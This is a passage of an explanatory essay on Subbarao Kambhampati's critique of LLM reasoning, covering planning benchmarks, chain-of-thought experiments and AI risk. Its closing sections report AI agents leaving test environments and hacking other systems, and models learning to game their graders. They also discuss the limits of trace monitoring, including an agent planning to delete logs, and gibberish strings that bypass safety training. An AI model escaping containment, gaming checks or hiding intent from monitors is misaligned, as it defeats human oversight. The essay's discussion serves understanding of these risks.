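He goes further and says the process turns reasoning into retrieval. In the timeline of the April interview, this appears as a question about whether such training is reasoning or "case-based retrieval". A case-based system stores solved problems, finds one that resembles the new problem and adapts its solution. Kambhampati built planners of this kind early in his career, so he may not mean the comparison as a criticism. In his account, training supplies worked cases of increasing length, and the model does well up to the length they cover. For instance, a model trained to multiply numbers of a certain size soon gets worse as the numbers grow beyond that size.

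His group made a related technical argument about reinforcement learning, which is most useful when a program makes a series of decisions and has to work out which of them mattered. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of training language models removes that problem, because the model in effect makes one choice, the whole answer, and gets one reward for it. On this view, training amounts to collecting the model's own successful answers and teaching it to imitate them.

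Even if that is correct, it describes how the network was trained, not what it learned. A child can learn long division by imitating worked examples and end up able to divide any two numbers. The way to tell whether the model has learned the procedure or a large stock of cases is to test it on problems unlike the ones it trained on.

Outsiders can't easily ask that question, because companies don't disclose what they trained on. Kambhampati discusses this for about five minutes in the April interview. A company can generate millions of planning problems, solve them with a conventional planner and train on the results. A high score on a test would then not show that the model can solve new problems, because problems that were new to the test's writer could have been in the training data.

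The timeline also mentions τ-Bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service jobs, as an example of benchmarks that avoid interactions between actions. Actions interact when doing one thing spoils or enables another, as in the Sussman anomaly. An agent that has to change the delivery address on one order and refund another can do either first, so it hardly needs to plan. Valmeekam and colleagues had made the same complaint about the household tasks in earlier tests of planning. The objection is fair when such scores are treated as evidence of planning, but it may reasonably not matter to a company that wants to automate refunds.

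### What happened on harder planning problems

The best test of all this so far comes from planning researchers outside Kambhampati's group. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems across eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than a thousand steps. The models could not use tools, and VAL, the verifier that Kambhampati's group uses, checked every plan. Three conventional planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, got 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. This is how many of the 360 each one solved:

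| | Familiar names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

"LLMs can't plan" is no longer true of the best models. A model running alone beat the winners of the planning competition on problems far bigger than any in PlanBench. Disguising the names had reduced GPT-4's score almost to zero, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems out of 245.

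The model often recognized the disguised puzzles. Its intermediate tokens show it identifying Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, but never the remaining four. If its performance depended on recognition, the disguise should have hurt much more in the domains it didn't recognize. Instead, its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others.

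That is hard to reconcile with retrieval in any ordinary sense. The text of these problems was new, the names were meaningless, and in half the domains the model gave no sign of having identified the puzzle. Kambhampati can still say that Google may have trained on many problems with the same structure, and nobody outside the company can rule that out. But he would then be using "retrieval" to describe a model correctly carrying out a method on new problems with hundreds of objects. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the towers, and we would say that a person who did this knew how to solve the puzzle.

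The older methods still have advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 Rovers problems, which involve planning for exploration vehicles, and 22 Sokoban problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and 15. Planners typically need seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of expensive chips. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan, however long, and they think planners keep a decisive lead when the task is to find the shortest one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) begins to examine that question. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. VAL could identify those failures, so Kambhampati's case for verifiers holds up better than his case for retrieval.

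### Does it matter how the models work?

Nineteen minutes into the April interview, according to its timeline, the conversation turns to whether it matters how the models work if they answer the questions we care about. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI found it more productive to talk about what models can do than about why. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought it depends. Biologists use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins even though nobody knows quite how it works. But where answers are hard to check, she wants them to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust the systems.

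Kambhampati told the magazine that science has to understand "what the current thing does and what it cannot do". He placed the models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, and said "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm". He also said "we are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model that in May 2026 had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

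He told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software often guides them and checks their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

In one way this is what Kambhampati has recommended since 2024, because a model generated the proof and a program checked it. No one has to trust Claude, or decide whether it reasons, to accept the theorem. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

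The unit distance result is harder to fit with approximate retrieval, because the question was open and there was no finished solution to retrieve. In his account, a model stitches together a plausible result from the kinds of steps it has seen, and that may be true here. But mathematicians also combine known techniques, so that description would no longer separate retrieval from reasoning. The Clever Hans objection doesn't work either, because nobody who questioned the model knew the answer.

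The same result weakens the claim that a model needs a separate verifier while it works. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the OpenAI model reasoned without Lean, as people do. This fits Kambhampati's later view better than his 2024 view, because in the later one the checking has already happened during training.

Such training is easiest in mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kambhampati's account of verifiers predicts this gap, but the gap isn't evidence for retrieval, because a model that learned real procedures from its rewards would also improve fastest where someone could supply the rewards.

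### World models

Outside mathematics and puzzles, someone first has to find out what actions do. A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. The preconditions and effects in Blocksworld form a tiny, handwritten world model. Some researchers hope to learn much bigger ones from video. According to the summary of *Reasoning Models and Planning*, Kambhampati thinks relying on video alone is the wrong approach.

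According to the timeline, his example is the pick and roll, a basketball play in which one player blocks a defender to free a teammate and then runs toward the basket. The point seems to be that the name describes what matters in the play, regardless of who is playing or where they stand, while video shows ten people moving around a court. A coach can plan with the name, whereas planning frame by frame would mean predicting an enormous amount of detail that doesn't affect the play.

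That is a good argument for using abstractions, but a weaker one for getting them from language. Animals do a fair amount of physical planning without words, and a network trained on enough basketball might form its own equivalent of the pick and roll. Language does give a system millions of abstractions that people have already found useful, and it would be odd to throw them away. But people rarely write down how hard to grip a wet glass, and the video may help more with that.

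## What does he say about chains of thought, AGI and AI risk?

Kambhampati argues that the text a reasoning model writes before its answer helps it get the answer right but isn't a record of how the model reached that answer. He makes this case at length in his papers, and he discussed it for much of the half hour before the April 2026 interview turned to safety. He has said far less in public about existential risk.

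### Worked examples in a prompt

"Chain of thought" was originally a way of prompting. The user puts a few solved problems in the prompt, with their working, and the model imitates the working on a new problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether models learn a procedure this way. They used about the easiest Blocksworld problems there are, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The examples covered only small problems, while the test towers had up to 20 blocks. These are the scores on 261 problems:

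| What the prompt adds | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| Working that suits any planning problem | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Working that suits any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% |
| Working that suits only this kind of tower | 59.3% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that worked examples help only when they are very similar to the problem. The table only partly supports this, because the method for any Blocksworld problem did nearly as well as the narrowest one with GPT-4 and better than it with Claude.

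The better evidence is that accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, whereas someone who has learned to stack blocks in order can stack 20 almost as easily as three. Accuracy also fell steeply on long arithmetic expressions, although every model tested got all 118 possible single steps right.

In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4-Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. It scored 56% with no examples, 99% with correct worked examples and 97% with incorrect ones, a result that pointed to the group's next experiment.

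### Training on the wrong working

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether the working has to be right when a model trains on it. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The working came from A*, a standard search program that gives each square n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to that square, and h(n) is an estimate of the number left to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps exploring the square with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. Whenever it lists a new square or finishes with one, it prints a line of the trace, giving the square's coordinates and these two numbers. A program can replay the trace line by line and catch any illegal step, such as entering a wall, but nobody can check in that way the pages of English that DeepSeek's R1 produces.

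One model trained on mazes and correct paths alone. Others also saw the A* trace for each maze. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the correct path but with the working for some other maze. Each training set had 500,000 mazes and each test had 1,000. This is how often the models found a valid path:

| Trained on | Tested on | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
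|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like mazes | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models did far better when they wrote a trace first, even if they had been trained on traces from the wrong mazes. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped with mixed training data and recovered when nearly all the traces were wrong, so they suggest that what helps the model is a consistent pattern.

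Models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a valid path after an invalid trace. Invalid traces preceded 2% of the valid paths from the model trained on mazes without loops and 19% of those from the model trained on random walls. Valmeekam and colleagues treat anything short of perfect agreement as a sign that the trace is an unreliable guide. That seems harsh, because a single bad step in a trace of thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid. But the link between valid traces and valid paths weakened on harder problems. On mazes that needed longer traces than any in training, only about half of the valid paths followed a valid trace.

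The experiment shows that a model can benefit from traces that have nothing to do with the problem, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores their content. The models trained on swapped traces must have found their paths without a useful trace, so a network could solve these mazes internally. On a problem too long for that, the model may have to write down intermediate results and use them later.

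*State over Tokens* (2025) describes intermediate tokens in roughly this way. A language model starts a fresh computation for each token, and the text so far carries the state of the work. The paper warns against reading that text as ordinary English, because the words may function differently for the model than for the reader.

### Does a longer trace mean a harder problem?

Researchers often treat a long trace as a sign that the model is thinking harder. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of each model's trace with the length of the A* trace for the same maze, which measures how much searching the maze requires. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between the two lengths was 0.98 on other mazes of that kind, but only 0.02 on mazes with random walls.

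Kambhampati's group also gave a model 100 grids in which the start and goal were in open space. It solved five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. The group concludes that the length of a chain of thought has more to do with how unfamiliar a problem is than with how hard it is.

The open grids are good evidence for this. The random walls are weaker evidence, because the model solved none of those mazes, so the length of its traces there shows only what it does when it fails. R1's training method spreads one reward evenly over all the tokens in an answer. The group argues that this encourages longer answers and explains why R1's traces grew during training. DeepSeek took that growth as a sign that R1 was learning to reason.

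### What the tokens do

If the tokens aren't a record of reasoning, Kambhampati needs another account of why they help. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, offer one that they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

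On this view, training teaches the model to write its own prompt augmentation. The extra text doesn't have to make sense to a person. Attackers, for example, can get a model to ignore its safety training by adding certain strings of gibberish to a prompt. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the process is like mumbling to jog your memory.

He also thinks that training on final answers gradually removes whatever meaning the tokens had. Because developers don't grade the trace, a false one that precedes a right answer gets the same reward as a true one. The traces sound human because the model first learned to write from human text, but training on final answers doesn't keep them accurate. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without readable examples, mixed English and Chinese in its traces.

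The maze models provide mixed evidence for this. After further training that rewarded only valid paths, the random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. But the model trained on mazes without loops also improved, from 80% to 90%, and about 98% of its traces remained valid.

Kambhampati worries that people trust an answer more when they see the model's working beside it. In a 2026 study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, if they also saw the model's trace or a summary of it. That is a good reason not to present a trace as an explanation, whatever role its tokens turn out to play in producing the answer.

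### From small mazes to frontier models

The maze networks had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and were not trained on any English. A frontier model learns how people use words like "therefore" before it is trained to reason, so its traces might mean more. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including critics of AI reasoning, accepted that negative results from smaller models may not apply to the latest ones.

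Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model about 20 times larger, on the mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Li and others, who trained a model on math solutions full of wrong calculations and found that it still improved a lot.

Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of larger models, from Northeastern University and Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in the traces had minimal effect on the answers to math questions. This fits the claim that traces are unreliable, but the other 40% to 70% of the steps did have some effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces were at least partly about the problem, since they correctly named some of the disguised planning puzzles. But the model handled the disguise about as well on the puzzles it never named, so naming a puzzle may not have been what produced the plan.

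David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern, is more moderate. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, he calls the trace "somewhat of a window" and says it is incomplete but worth reading and auditing. He agrees with much of Kambhampati's case. For example, a model might invent its own jargon, and training it not to write offensive things may also teach it to keep them out of its trace.

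Bau also described preliminary work by his student Koyena Pal, who moved traces from one model to another. The second model tended to follow a stronger model's trace to a similar conclusion, and people found the more effective traces easier to interpret. By contrast, Kambhampati's group found that R1's rambling traces were the most useful for training another model, but people rated them the least interpretable. The two studies measured different kinds of usefulness, so both could be right.

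If an agent writes in its reasoning trace that it plans to delete the logs, a safety monitor should stop it and investigate, even if traces are often inaccurate. But a harmless-looking trace is poor evidence that the agent is harmless. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings, and would have a third party check the solution or decision instead. That is right where such a check exists, but monitoring traces is still better than having no warning at all where it doesn't.

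Most people couldn't do this monitoring anyway, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only summaries of the raw traces. Bau also suggests looking inside the network. If a model denies that it rejected a loan application because the applicant is a woman, researchers can find where it represents gender, switch the value and see whether the decision changes.

### Claims about AGI

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kambhampati mainly objects to companies and researchers who announce abilities before they have shown them. He told Quanta Magazine that some people claim AI has an ability now because it may have it later, which he called "investment" rather than science.

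He contrasts language models, which are broad and shallow, with older systems such as Deep Blue, which did one thing extremely well. "The boundaries of what language models know and don't know are very jagged," he told Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. This is the same idea as the "fractal intelligence" of the January 2025 interview, and it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

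Gary Marcus has drawn stronger conclusions from Kambhampati's work. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he discussed a 2025 Apple paper that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Giving models the solution procedure didn't help. Marcus linked these results to Kambhampati's earlier findings and concluded that language models are not a direct route to an AGI that could transform society for the good.

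Kambhampati's own message, which Marcus quotes, was milder. He wrote that the models' failure to learn an algorithm reliably "is not a complete deal killer on their use". OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's result came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

### Existential risk and the safety of agents

There is little record of Kambhampati's views on existential risk. The timeline of *Reasoning Models and Planning* lists three and a half minutes on "Safety: Hinton, Bengio, LeCun", followed by two and a half on "Existential risk vs real safety work". The second heading suggests that he has a low opinion of work on existential risk, but the hosts may have chosen the words. The notes don't include what he said about any of the three men.

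Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks but disagree about its risks. In 2023, VentureBeat placed Hinton and Bengio among those highly concerned about existential risk, and LeCun among those who thought the concern overblown. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. Three of the five experts questioned for that article said AI does not pose an existential risk. Kambhampati may agree with LeCun, but the headings alone don't show that he does.

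Kambhampati discusses agents, which are models that act through tools such as running code or sending email, more in his written work. He and his colleagues separate an agent's private trace from its tool calls. The trace needs to work only for the model, which can freely revise a bad idea there. But another program has to understand a tool call, and the call may do something that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

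The remedy is to check the agent's actions along the way, and his group has extended LLM-Modulo to do this, calling the extension LLM-Process-Modulo. These checks are useful whether or not the model has goals of its own. But someone has to specify which actions are unacceptable, and that is much harder for an office assistant than for Blocksworld, because an action such as deleting a file may be exactly what the user wanted.

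### Would weak reasoning make AI safe?

Doubts about reasoning affect the debate on risk mainly through timelines, the forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In June 2024 the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax argued in the LessWrong post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that short timelines are less plausible if language models are fundamentally incapable of general reasoning. In the introduction to a later series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax added that an AI system that couldn't schedule a meeting could hardly carry out a coup. Many forecasts of rapid progress also assume that models will speed up AI research, which requires reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

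That argument is reasonable, but its premise is now much weaker. The writer later added a note saying that o1-preview's results on ordinary and disguised Blocksworld should make readers significantly more confident that language models can reason generally. Kambhampati's own group had run those tests. Newer models have since matched conventional planners on far larger problems.

Even if the premise were true, it wouldn't make AI safe, because a system can do harm without reasoning in Kambhampati's sense. Adapting a known cyberattack to a new target may need little more than approximate retrieval. Attackers can tell whether a break-in worked, so by his account of verifiers, AI should improve quickly at hacking. Criminals can also run a model in a loop with a verifier, as LLM-Modulo does. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents leaving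 test environments and hacking other systems.

His doubts about reasoning traces are, if anything, a reason to worry more about AI risk. If a trace doesn't show how a model reached a decision, developers lose one of the easier ways to notice that something is wrong.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, is much more alarmed. When he joined the company's board in September, he wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

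Christiano and Kambhampati both stress that developers reward models for results that score well. Kambhampati concludes that the text a model writes before its answer can lose its meaning. Christiano fears that models are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. If Christiano is right, external verifiers would help less than Kambhampati hopes, because a model could learn to pass the checks while doing something nobody had thought to check for.
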